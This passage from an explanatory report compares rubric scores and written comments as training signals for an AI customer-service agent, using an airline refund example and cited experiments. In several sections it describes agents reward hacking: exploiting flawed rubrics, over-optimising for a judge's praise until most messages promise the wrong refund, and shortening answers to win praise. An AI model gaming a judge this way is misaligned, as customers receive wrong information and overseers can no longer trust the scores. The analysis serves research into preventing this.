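Suppose a judge awards 5 points for the right refund and another 5 in total for confirming the cancellation, giving a payment date and thanking the customer. A curt message that promises the right refund and a complete, friendly message that promises the wrong one both score 5. GRPO treats them alike, even though the judge has recorded how they differ. Adding more criteria that are easy to meet would give the message with the wrong refund the higher score.

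Agents can exploit rubrics. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, described in the section on measurement, the weaker judge made marking errors and the criteria themselves were flawed.

Ye and Benton found that rewriting the rubric during training had limited benefit. In each round, a strong model compared the expert's assessments with the weak scorer's and wrote new rubrics. The researchers tried 20 and combined the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's. For stories, the expert's ratings rose in the first round, then hardly improved. By the later rounds, the agent was already scoring close to the maximum, even under new rubrics. For research plans, repeated rewriting did no better than the original instructions. Giving the scorer examples of expert assessments instead of a rubric usually led to even faster over-optimisation.

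Ye and Benton also found that training on a scorer could lower the expert's ratings even while the scorer still agreed with the expert on average. A rubric that ranks current attempts reasonably well may therefore be a poor one to train on.

### Whether comments can be gamed

Luo and colleagues present verbal feedback as a way to avoid the risk of reward hacking. Their own mathematics suggests a more limited claim. They show that the ideal feedback-conditional policy is also the policy that maximises

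average of log P(favourable comment given task and response) − KL divergence from the starting policy

This is the KL-penalised objective from the first section with λ = 1, where the score is the log-probability of praise. Each further round of conditioning on the same praise multiplies each output's probability by its chance of praise again, so k rounds have the same effect as setting λ = 1/k.

The airline's three messages show what could follow. Suppose the judge praises the plain message 80% of the time, the vague one 20% of the time, and the gushing one, which promises the wrong refund, every time. If the agent learns perfectly in every round, the results are:

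| Rounds | Plain / vague / gushing | Share of messages praised | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% / 49% / 2% | 51% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 77% / 19% / 4% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 5 | 89% / 0% / 11% | 82% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 22% / 0% / 78% | 96% | 0.51 |

The agent over-optimises for praise just as it would for a score. This result comes from a calculation with an invented judge, and real training might stop long before round 20.

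Luo and colleagues compared the scores that GPT-5-nano gave during training to a model trained with GRPO and a model trained on comments. The GRPO model's scores rose well above the other model's, although the two ended with almost the same accuracy. Luo and colleagues conclude that their method avoids reward hacking. The result suggests that some of GRPO's extra score brought no extra accuracy, but it doesn't show that a biased judge's comments are safe to train on. With their own method, when the favourable comments praised concise answers, the model wrote shorter and shorter responses and training became unstable, so they removed comments about length.

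Ye and colleagues found that GRPO improved more than lessons did on the training requests, but less on new ones. They call this reward hacking, but it is closer to overfitting by the distinction in the first section. They say that a biased feedback model is a separate problem that their method doesn't address.

The guarantee for HELiX assumes that the true hypothesis fits the feedback best. If a judge consistently praises agents for giving customers what they ask for, the false hypothesis "refund whatever the customer expects" may fit the comments better than the true one, in which case HELiX would discard the true one.

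Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for prompts that made a model fail. It found one that added irrelevant trivia to the instructions and cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The model mostly copied the answer placeholder from the instructions without filling it in. Reflection therefore optimises for whatever the score rewards, even if that is harmful, although they didn't test GEPA against a flawed score.

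None of these experiments measured whether an agent learns a judge's known bias more slowly from comments than from scores. The airline could test this by training one agent on the judge's scores and another on the judge's comments, then comparing the refunds each agent promises with the payment records at several points in training.

Comments do have the practical advantage that people can read them. If the judge keeps writing "warm and reassuring" about messages with the wrong refund, a member of staff can spot the pattern before training starts.

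### When a plain score does as well

A score loses no information when the goal has only two outcomes. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated policy that chooses among 200 tokens. When every token was either right or wrong, training on a pass/fail score gave nearly the same results as copying the ideal probabilities. When the ideal probabilities varied smoothly and the score had five levels, the score-trained policy gave equal probability to all tokens with the top score, although some were better than others.

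The airline can easily check its database to see whether the refund is $180. A pass/fail score is enough if the agent already succeeds on some attempts and the airline can afford thousands of them. Comments are more useful when the agent always fails for a reason someone can explain, or when each attempt is expensive.

Written comments are also useful for the closing message. If the judge gives all eight messages in a group 9 out of 10, GRPO gets no training signal from the scores, but the judge may still have written that one message buries the payment date in the last line.
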